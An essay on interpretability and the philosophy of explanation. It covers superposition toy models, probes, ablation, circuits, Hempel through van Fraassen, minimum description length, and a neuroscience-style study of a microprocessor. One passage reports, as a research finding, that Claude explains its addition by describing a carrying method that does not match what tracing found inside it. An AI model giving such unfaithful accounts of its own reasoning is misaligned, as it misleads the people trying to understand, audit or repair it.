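# What Counts as an Explanation of a Neural Network: Faithfulness, Usefulness and the Risk of False Understanding

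## What is left to explain when every number in the network is known?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and most current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots, are built around one. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good, rather than writing the rules the system follows. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design this training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

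Anyone who has a neural network's file can look up every number in it, run the network on any input and record each intermediate result. It is still hard to explain what all those numbers do together, and this difficulty is easiest to see in a very small network.

### A network small enough to read

The basic unit of a network, a neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer of neurons takes its inputs from the layer before. A layer's *activation* is the list of numbers it computes for a particular input. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

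Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, the size of a number without its sign. Give one neuron the weight 1 and the other the weight −1, and let the output add their results:

abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −3, the positive-side neuron receives −3 and passes on 0, the negative-side neuron receives 3 and passes on 3, and the output is 3. For x = 5, the positive-side neuron passes on 5, the negative-side neuron passes on 0, and the output is 5.

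Training can find these weights automatically. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers (the *loss*) and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the loss. It then repeats the process many times. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network with three inputs and six neurons this way. Apart from the scale of the weights, it arrived at the solution above, with one positive-side and one negative-side neuron for each input. The scale can vary because doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. Many different lists of weights therefore carry out this one method, so even in this small network the list is not quite the same thing as the explanation.

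Knowing every weight falls much further short of an explanation when neurons are scarce. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and only 40 neurons, enough for at most 20 inputs if each has two neurons to itself. When the inputs were rarely zero, each neuron learned to respond to a single input. When the inputs were almost always zero, every neuron responded to several. They call this *superposition*, where the network represents more features than it has neurons. A *feature* here is a direction in the space of possible activations that represents one property. In a milder case, they worked out how neurons share inputs. One neuron receives two inputs with unequal weights, such as 2 and −½, and passes them on with weights of ½ and 2, so one input interferes badly with the other but not the reverse. Another neuron then suppresses the worst of the interference. This explains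 most of the weights, but they had only a guess about the few that remained.

Even though the task was only to compute the absolute value, explaining the network required piecing together evidence and left some questions unanswered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of this line of work, adds that the experiment establishes the mechanism only for the toy network the team inspected, whereas large language models have billions of weights.

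Anyone with a complete list of a network's weights can predict its output for any input, such as a photograph, by carrying out the multiplications. But if somebody asks why the network labelled that photograph a cat, the list provides only the same multiplications. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) posed this puzzle to neuroscientists. For an artificial network, researchers already have the full wiring, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history, which is more than any neuroscientist can hope to have for a brain, yet it is still unclear what it would mean to understand the network.

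### The recipe and the product

One response is to study the program that made the network instead of the trained network itself. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Students learn to follow the code in a course, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels they grasp the weights. The same contrast holds for language models. In *microgpt*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy presents a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and describes everything beyond those lines as "just efficiency".

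Lillicrap and Kording think the gap between knowing a network's numbers and understanding the network comes down to compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. No equivalent is known for Go. People have long written instructional books about it, but any short set of rules leaves out a great deal that matters. Networks trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of natural photographs, are hard to shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and the shrunken versions are no easier for a person to read. They stay large because of the world they have to represent. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts can't be derived from a principle, so a system that knows them has to store them. A short account of such a system presumably can't work as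 well as the system does. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise studying a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, and asking how it learns to work. They give the same advice for brains.

This is persuasive if understanding a network means having a compact replacement for it, but most why-questions can be answered with less. Someone who wants to know why a network confused two photographs needs only the part of what it learned that bears on those two, not what it learned about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a lossy model of, say, eye movements could be useful in practice. They also allow that someone may yet find an "intermediate language" for trained networks. Their test for such a language is whether engineers could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training.

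A very small case now seems to meet that test. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a trained network whose 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of them active at once. Each input has a codeword, a pattern of neurons that respond to it. A description made up of the codewords and three other numbers recovers most of the network's performance, and equivalent networks can be built from codes designed by hand. The result is encouraging, though the task involves no real-world concepts.

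The idea of explaining networks through their training has grown into a research programme. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, hold that the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", and that a "learning mechanics" is emerging to deal with it. For example, theorists can exactly solve the equations of training for networks without steps like the ReLU, and the solutions show that these networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. Simple empirical laws relate a large model's final loss to its size, its data and the amount of computation used to train it. Some object that decades of theory have produced no such science. Simon, Kunin and colleagues reply that the successful systems worth explaining are recent and that experiments on them are inexpensive. But they mostly want to predict coarse aggregates.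 They liken their theory to physics and the study of trained mechanisms to biology, and concede that the physics alone is too low-level to settle questions of meaning. So even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it would leave the question about the cat open.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider the question "why did a model do X on Y input" useful to companies but scientifically limited. They want researchers to ask instead why the model developed the behaviour. Their best example concerns selective neurons, which respond to only one class of output, such as one kind of object. These neurons seemed interpretable, but one team found that they damage performance, and another found that they were left over from an early phase of training. Someone who studied only the finished network would naturally have assumed that they served a purpose.

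Biderman and colleagues also warn against explanations at the wrong level of detail. When researchers retrain the same architecture from a different random start, the broad mechanism often returns, but the particular neurons involved change. A claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects would then describe a chance feature of one training run. That objection is fair if the subject is language models in general, but an auditor who has to approve one particular model may care about that feature.

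### One output, an ability, a part, a history

The auditor and the theorist disagree about what needs explaining. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum*, and many arguments about interpretability arise because people have chosen different ones without saying so. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model made one particular decision and asking how it solves a whole class of problems. We can also ask what a given component does, and how training produced any of this. Addition can illustrate all four questions.

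When asked for 36 + 59, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps behind that answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and the two results combine to give 95.

How language models add in general is a larger question. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices, using a method named the "Clock" algorithm. Such an explanation has to hold across many sums, and it may not show much about what went wrong in one of them.

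We may also want to know what one part of the network does. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a single "addition module" in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses to answer both "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?". A researcher who had tested it only on sums would have called it an arithmetic component and missed its role in calculating days of the week.

These findings don't explain why training led to helices and rough estimates when the textbooks in the training data teach carrying. Answering this historical question requires different evidence, from snapshots taken during training or from many training runs under altered conditions.

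### The instruments

Researchers have fairly few basic tools for this, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys them at length. The two-neuron network for absolute values is a convenient example on which to try several of them.

A *saliency map* scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how strongly a small change in it would alter the output. It doesn't show how the network gets from input to output. For a network that computes the absolute value of x, the score is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. Any other network that computes the same function would get the same map, even if it used a different method.

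A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. A probe trained on the two hidden neurons could detect whether x is negative, because the negative-side neuron is active only then. But the output adds the two neurons, which discards that information. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present but does not show that the network uses it.

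To find out how a network uses an internal state, researchers *intervene* by changing that state and observing the output. One kind of intervention, *ablation*, removes a component or sets it to a neutral value. Fixing the negative-side neuron at zero leaves the small network correct on positive numbers but makes it return 0 for every negative one, which shows that the neuron supplies the output for negative numbers.

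In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. Copying the negative-side neuron's value from the run on −5 into the run on 3 raises the output from 3 to 8, so the neuron evidently matters. But no real input makes both neurons active at once, so the experiment also puts the network into a state it never reaches on its own.

Under superposition, single neurons mix several properties, so researchers need other tools. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. Barez and colleagues report that retraining from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the features.

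A *transcoder* is built much like the autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, again through a few active features. It therefore describes what the layer does, whereas the autoencoder describes what an activation contains.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. The standard example comes from small language models that read the sequence A B C A B and predict C. One component copies information about each item to the position after it. A later component uses that information to find what followed B last time, and raises the score of C. Researchers look for circuits behind a single answer or behind performance on a whole set of examples, so here too they must choose what to explain. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the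 variation in behaviour.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

Once researchers have chosen what to explain and used their tools to produce an explanation, people judge it by at least three standards, often without saying which. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a person. It is *faithful* if it is true of the computation. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs, while mechanistic faithfulness also requires that their steps match. An explanation is *useful* if it helps somebody do a task better, such as predicting, repairing or auditing the network. Barez and colleagues propose measuring one sort of usefulness by how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with the explanation than without it.

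An account of a neural network can be faithful without being useful. The full list of weights is as faithful as an account can be, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. This is clear without choosing among philosophers' rival theories of explanation or applying formal tests of faithfulness, which mostly rely on interventions.

Claude's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 shows the opposite failure. When asked how it got 95, the model writes that it added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is plausible and, for this sum, even behaviourally faithful, since the school method does give 95. But it doesn't match what Lindsey and colleagues traced inside the model, which was a rough estimate of the sum and a separate calculation of the final digit. A child learning to add could use Claude's explanation, but an engineer trying to repair a wrong sum would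 look for a faulty carry when the tracing found no carrying step.

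## What do philosophers of science count as an explanation?

Philosophers of science have tried since the 1940s to say what separates an explanation from a merely true description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining how the species developed or why it behaves as it does. Similarly, a full list of Claude's weights is true, but it doesn't explain why the model answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Five accounts of explanation matter most here, and applying them to this answer shows how much they differ.

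### Five accounts of one sum

Carl Hempel, who set out his account with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, treated explanation as a kind of deduction. The premises must be true, and at least one must be a law of nature that the deduction depends on. For example, all gases expand when heated under constant pressure, and this gas was heated under constant pressure, so it expanded. For Hempel, understanding why an event happened means seeing from such a deduction that it was to be expected.

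The list of weights does surprisingly well by this standard. If we treat the network as a general rule (for any input, carry out these multiplications) and add the prompt, the answer 95 follows with certainty. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. They don't think it is usually a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Hempel might have refused to call a rule about one network a law, but he never found a definition of "law" that satisfied him.

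The standard counterexample to Hempel is a flagpole. From its height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, we can deduce the length of its shadow, and this explains the shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, if we know that Claude adds two-digit numbers correctly, that one number was 36 and that the answer was 95, we can deduce that the user typed 59, but this doesn't explain why the user typed it. Deductions can also contain irrelevant premises. In Wesley Salmon's example, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so he does not become pregnant.

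James Woodward (2003) deals with both problems by requiring explanations to cite causes, which he defines in terms of possible experiments. On his account, C causes E if some possible *intervention* on C, a change that can affect E only through C, would change E. An explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. The pills fail this test because Jones would not have become pregnant without them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) adds that such relationships hold over a limited range. For example, a spring stops obeying Hooke's law when it is stretched too far.

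For the sum, Woodward would want to know what Claude answers if the second number is 58, or if an experimenter forces the final-digit pathway to signal a 6. Ablation and patching are interventions of this kind, so research on circuits fits his account well. But some explanations don't seem to depend on any possible intervention. Numbers ending in 6 and 9 must add up to a number ending in 5, because the tens only add multiples of ten, and no intervention can change that. The philosopher Marc Lange gives the example of a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Woodward can accept that this is an explanation, but his account doesn't cover it.

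An intervention can also show that a part matters without showing how it works, just as a trial can show that a drug cures people without showing what it does in the body. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) argued that explaining a phenomenon requires describing its mechanism, that is, the parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon from start to finish. A mechanist who asks about 95 wants to know which components produce the estimate of about 92, which ones turn 6 and 9 into a final 5, and where the two results meet.

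Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Craver regards the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a "mechanism sketch", because it gives a role to channels in the cell membrane without specifying how molecules open and close them. But too much detail can obscure an explanation. Someone who traced every molecule in an expanding gas would miss that vast numbers of other trajectories lead to the same final pressure. The hardest cases for mechanists are systems that behave alike despite having different parts. Magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points, where one state of matter gives way to another, and physicists explain this by showing that most of the details make no difference. Networks retrained from different random starts raise a similar puzzle when they reach the same ability with different neurons.

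Philip Kitcher (1989) looked at a whole body of science instead of a single derivation. He held that scientists explain by deriving as many phenomena as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, with strict limits on what fits each pattern. He handles the flagpole by arguing that one pattern, which traces a thing's dimensions to how it came about, already covers poles, mountains and stars, so a second pattern that derives dimensions from shadows would add no new conclusions. Kitcher would probably be less interested in one answer of 95 than in Goodfire's addition module, which lets a single pattern cover both 7 + 9 and two days after Friday. The usual objection is that Newton's laws let us derive the planets' present motions from their future ones as economically as their future motions from their present ones, but we ordinarily think that the present explains the future, not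 the other way round.

Bas van Fraassen (1980) thought that theorists had left out the person asking for the explanation. On his account, an explanation answers a why-question, which contrasts what happened with an alternative that is often unstated. The model answered 95 rather than 94 because its final-digit pathway settled on 5, and 95 rather than 85 because its rough estimate came out near 92. Why it answered 95 rather than writing three lines of working may have more to do with how Anthropic trained it to reply. Context also determines what sort of information is relevant, such as causes or functions. Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen had put no limit on relevance, so an astrologer could explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. He can answer that current science rules out astral influence, but that answer helps least in fields such as interpretability,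 where scientists still disagree about what explains what.

The tracing by Lindsey and colleagues therefore partly meets the standards of Woodward and the mechanists. It doesn't supply the law Hempel requires, and it does little to meet Kitcher's standard until somebody finds the same pathways at work elsewhere. Most of van Fraassen's critics can accept his point about contrasts, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a contrast just specifies more exactly what somebody wants explained. The main dispute is whether, once the question is fixed, the facts alone decide if an answer is right or the interests of the person asking still play a part. Realists and pragmatists about neural networks also disagree about this.

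### Does understanding require truth?

Scientists routinely break Hempel's rule that the premises of an explanation must be true. Physicists explain how gases behave by assuming molecules that take up no space and do not attract one another, though no such molecules exist. Michael Strevens defends this practice in *Depth* (2008). He argues that a good idealisation is false only about things that make no difference to the outcome, and that a reader who knows this also learns which things those are.

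Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik go further. In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they are a lasting part of understanding, not a temporary aid. For her, a falsehood is true enough if it highlights something the real system shares and its inaccuracy doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that idealisations are found throughout science, and that science aims at understanding more than at truth. She challenges Strevens with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists apply to all kinds of predators and prey. Lions and zebras have little in common physically with spiders and flies, so Strevens has to count the equations alone as a rather shallow explanation. Potochnik replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the ecologists who use them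 seem content.

These arguments do not justify every falsehood about a network. Saying that one pathway in Claude "estimates" the sum at about 92 simplifies a great many activations, probably harmlessly. But Claude's own account of carrying the 1 is false about the step being explained, so Strevens could not defend it, and it is hard to see how Elgin could either if the purpose is to understand Claude.

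In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan considers networks that scientists use to study something else, such as a disease. Sullivan argues that understanding is limited mainly by *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the network's complexity or opacity. For example, doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so a network that sorts photographs of moles into cancerous and harmless may help them understand the disease even if they know little about the network's weights. Evidence connecting faces with crime is missing, and making a network that predicts criminality from faces completely transparent would not supply it.

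*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) summarises the view that a network with a weak link to a phenomenon offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows how the phenomenon could come about. Jensen questions this view and instead discusses such networks as phenomenological models, which capture regularities without describing what produces them.

Sullivan is concerned with using a network to understand the world, whereas interpretability researchers want to understand the network itself. Opacity matters a great deal in their work because the network's inner workings are the phenomenon they study. Sullivan's idea of a link between a model and its target still applies, because a circuit diagram is itself a model, and its target is the network. Even a clear diagram shows only how the network could produce its output until someone gathers evidence that the network does produce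 it that way.

### An explanation already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist side. On their *Explanatory View*, a network that generalises already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and the researcher's job is to extract it. They contrast this with treating the network as an oracle, which people can trust only on its track record. They argue that training data inherits regularities from the world, and that a network that does well on unseen examples must have picked up some of them, which requires internal structure. They call an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure its *ur-explanation*.

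A researcher's explanation is then *explanatorily faithful*, the account's term for mechanistic faithfulness, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations over some range of inputs. The account takes its test for whether an activation represents a property from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and altering the activation must be able to mislead the network.

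The two-neuron network for absolute values meets the first condition for the sign of x, but not the other two. Swapping its two hidden values makes a probe give the wrong sign but doesn't change the output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations. An explanation must be *model-level*, meaning it concerns the network itself rather than the surrounding product, including its sampling method, tools or written chain of thought. It must be *ontic*, meaning the entities in it are real. A story in which the aether pushes a bottle and the bottle pushes a pen off a desk is causal, but it fails this condition because the aether doesn't exist. An explanation must also be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning it traces each step from cause to effect without gaps. Saying that a heated rod expanded because all metals do would fail here, while describing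 how its atoms vibrate harder and move apart would pass. Finally, it must be *falsifiable*, meaning some test could show it to be wrong.

This excludes many explanations that other philosophers would accept, including those by law and by purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they only want to mark off one field, and that work outside it may well be useful. They also see a limit in the model-level condition, because when several AI agents work together, or one agent relies heavily on tools, the process that matters may not be inside any single network.

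The requirement of a gapless chain has a problem that Salmon's earlier theory of causal processes also faced. A cue stick passes momentum and chalk to a billiard ball, and the ball carries both, but only the momentum explains where the next ball goes. In a network, everything in one layer passes to the next, so an unbroken chain is easy to find and doesn't single out what matters. The requirement that the network *use* the information does single it out, and that requirement comes from interventions of the kind Woodward describes.

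Although their account is ontic, Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with the pragmatists that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter already understands and wants to do. Anybody who uses a sparse autoencoder, for instance, has already assumed that features are rarely active and lie along straight directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They admit that their whole project rests on a conjecture they do not argue for, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its weak form, the principle is that people can understand most of what is important in a network's behaviour, given the right explanation. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate.

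### Is the network's own explanation unique?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the ur-explanation is unique. They base this on the *no miracles argument*, which Hilary Putnam made famous: the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They apply it first to networks, arguing that it would be a miracle for them to predict new data extraordinarily well if their internal structure did not roughly match the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at layer after layer and still holds under interventions, it would be a miracle if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

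Van Fraassen rejected the original no-miracles argument. He thought the success of current theories was no miracle, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. Training selects a network's weights in much the same way. His reply accounts well for a network's success on its training data but less well for its success on new data, which is where Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument starts.

Even if the argument works both times, it supports only the claim that there is some structure and that a successful explanation comes close to it. It leaves open whether several explanations could be equally successful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add uniqueness to their conclusion without arguing for it.

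We can describe the absolute-value network in two ways. The obvious description is that it splits x into a positive part p and a negative part n, its two hidden activations, and then adds them. On every ordinary input, p − n equals x and p + n equals its absolute value. For x = −3, p is 0 and n is 3, so the difference is −3 and the sum is 3. We could therefore say instead that the hidden layer holds x and its absolute value, and that the network outputs the absolute value. Both descriptions fit every activation. They also agree under intervention: if we copy n = 5 into the run on x = 3, both give an output of 8. But they differ on which quantities the network works with and whether it has already computed the answer before the final step.

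A realist could say that this is one explanation in two notations. That seems fair, but then the explanation is unique only up to translation, and somebody has to say which translations are allowed. The realist could instead prefer p and n because the ReLU acts on those two values separately. That is a good reason, but it goes beyond matching the activations. Larger networks may also allow rival explanations that are not translations of each other.

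### Páez and the person who needs to understand

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Andrés Páez argues that researchers have no clear goal in explaining an AI system until they say what it means for their audience to understand it. He thinks nobody can give a strictly true explanation of many machine-learning models, so he relaxes that requirement and recommends approximate models, such as a decision tree that imitates the network. The tree helps people understand the system as a whole, as the ideal gas model helps students understand real gases.

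The branches of such a tree need not correspond to anything in the network, so the tree fails the ontic condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would class it with "just-so stories" that happen to fit. They also object on practical grounds that a network has too many possible inputs for any summary of its behaviour to cover. The summary has to leave some out or group them together, and it may fail in the unfamiliar cases where the stakes are high.

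Páez reasonably answers that his opponents also let purposes decide how precise an explanation must be. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is more than one way to be pragmatic. Woodward's theory serves the practical goal of control, but whether an intervention would change the outcome does not depend on who is asking. For Páez, whether an explanation succeeds depends partly on the people who receive it.

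The comparison with ideal gases also shows where his view is weakest. Physicists can rely on the ideal gas law because they know roughly when real gases depart from it. With a decision tree, someone has to find out where it departs from the network, which takes evidence about the network itself. A tested approximation may be enough for a bank's customer who only wants to know what would have got a loan approved. But an auditor looking for faults that nobody has thought of cannot tell in advance which inaccuracies are harmless. Some interpretability researchers have since taken a pragmatic approach too, judging their methods by results on practical tasks.

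### Explanatory virtues

Scientists often have to choose between explanations that fit the same data. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) gather criteria for that choice from several philosophical traditions and define most of them mathematically. They call a property an *explanatory virtue* only if it makes an explanation more likely to be true, not just more popular with scientists.

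*Accuracy* is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. *Fruitfulness* is the same probability, but for data that nobody had when devising the explanation. *Co-explanation* measures how much an explanation gains by accounting for observations together. Suppose an explanation gives each of two observed answers a probability of ½, but also implies that they must occur together. The pair then has a probability of ½, instead of the ¼ it would have if the answers were independent. This is a gain of one bit, because log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1.

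Simplicity is harder to pin down. We could count the entities in an explanation, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine simplicity with accuracy to define a virtue they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change to it raises the value of

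log(accuracy) − complexity

This penalises people who rescue a failing explanation by adding exceptions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate current methods. They find that circuits are testable but unify little, because researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. Researchers using sparse autoencoders can keep adding features without a clear reason, which makes those explanations easier to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi most favour *compact proofs*, in which researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance. Running the network on every possible input gives the tightest guarantee, but the proof is enormous. A good explanation makes the proof much shorter while keeping the guarantee fairly tight. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for much larger models.

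The weakest part is the idea that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. That may hold in physics, but training isn't guaranteed to produce networks that are simple by human standards, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons is a reason to expect that much of what networks store isn't simple.

### Counting the bits

The *minimum description length* principle puts simplicity and accuracy on one scale. Imagine that one researcher has to send another a complete specification of what a network does. She sends an explanation first, and then whatever corrections are needed to recover the network's actual behaviour:

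L(network) = L(explanation) + L(network | explanation)

L is a length in bits. The first term on the right is the complexity of the explanation, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct it.

Suppose a small network adds two single digits and gets three of the 100 possible sums wrong. Each answer takes 5 bits to write down. Each correction takes 12 bits, 7 to identify the sum and 5 to give the network's answer. Say the rule "it adds correctly" takes 40 bits, and a longer rule that also predicts two of the errors takes 70.

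| Explanation | Complexity | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all 100 answers | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| "It adds correctly" | 40 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 76 |
| Longer rule that predicts two errors | 70 | 1 × 12 = 12 | 82 |

The plain rule wins because two errors are too few to justify another 30 bits. If the network made ten errors and the longer rule predicted nine of them, the plain rule would take 160 bits in total, while the longer rule would still take only 82.

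Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build a theory on this formula, with one change. Because researchers have the network's exact specification, they can set a minimum standard of faithfulness and then look for the shortest explanation that meets it. If the standard allows at most one uncorrected error, this method selects the longer rule even in the original case. The user chooses the standard, so the best explanation again depends on the user's purposes.

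In the toy example, however, only the outputs are checked, and knowing that a network adds correctly doesn't show how it adds. Gauderis and colleagues therefore ask for *compositional faithfulness*. One must be able to reconstruct from the explanation what each component does, to within a set tolerance, and the components together must produce the behaviour of the whole network. Unlike Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, theirs does not assume that the components are layers, because a network can spread one step over several layers or fit several steps into one layer.

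They illustrate the complexity term with a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire in a diagram of the network. The total comes to 2,096 bits when the classifier is drawn as a single block. Dividing it into parts, with a shared stage that feeds both decisions, reduces the total to 1,824. Removing the wire from the shared stage to the colour decision reduces it to 1,744. This shortest version also shows that the classifier can judge colour without using the animal pathway, which the single block does not show.

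These totals leave out how hard the parts are for a person to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original without obviously being easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues measure this difficulty separately, and count a shorter description as an improvement only if the reduction in length is at least as large as any increase in difficulty. The difficulty depends on the concepts a person already has, so nobody can calculate it from the weights alone. Their guarantee that compression improves an explanation holds only if the code gives shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to interpret. Explanatory optimism is the reason to hope that a network's important parts have short descriptions in such a code. If every attempt to compress a particular network this way fails, Gauderis and colleagues take that as a sign that the optimism is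 misplaced for that network.

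## What did neuroscience learn about explanations that look right and are not?

Neuroscientists have tried to explain networks of neurons for much longer than AI researchers have, and the two fields now share many methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probing a network is essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method for reading information from brain scans. Mistakes with such methods are hard to catch in a brain because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscience's standard methods on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely.

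### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run video games, and it showed Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor at every moment. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, which covered only the start-up, with nobody playing.

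Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending the numbers in two registers (small stores on the chip) to a unit that adds them. That unit is built from one-bit adders, the adders from logic gates, and the gates from transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least some of this hierarchy.

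Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring. An algorithm that groups transistors by their connections sorted those in part of the chip into several "types", such as transistors that hold a value in step with the clock and transistors that mostly invert a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and global wiring. The wiring diagram had made the simulation possible, but they had no method for working out from it what the circuits do.

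Next they did the equivalent of a lesion study on the chip, forcing one transistor at a time permanently on and checking whether each of the three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, but 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. No transistor is specific to any game, though it would be natural to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor helps with some simple operation such as addition, and presumably a game fails when its start-up needs that operation in a way the others don't. The pattern would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

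Jonas and Kording then treated each switch from off to on as if it were a nerve impulse, and plotted how often a transistor switched against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists use such *tuning curves* to work out what a neuron responds to. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording looked at five of these and knew from the chip's design that none had anything directly to do with pixel brightness. The curves probably reflect different stages of the game, since the picture and the chip's activity both change from stage to stage.

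Correlations between transistors were no more informative. In a sample of 64, most pairs were barely correlated, yet a model that assumed independence was very poor at predicting the joint activity of many transistors. Recordings from real neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often hope it will reveal how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

Brain researchers also average the activity of many neurons in one place and call the result a *local field potential*. The equivalent averages on the chip looked much like brain signals, with rhythms that differed from region to region. Some neuroscientists think such rhythms help brain regions communicate, but on the chip they are by-products of the computation.

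*Granger causality* gave a mixture of right and wrong answers, which nobody could have told apart without the chip's design. The method tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another, beyond what the second signal's own past provides. From the regional averages, Jonas and Kording correctly inferred that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder influences the chip's status bits. But for Pitfall they found no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although there is one, and for Donkey Kong they inferred communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

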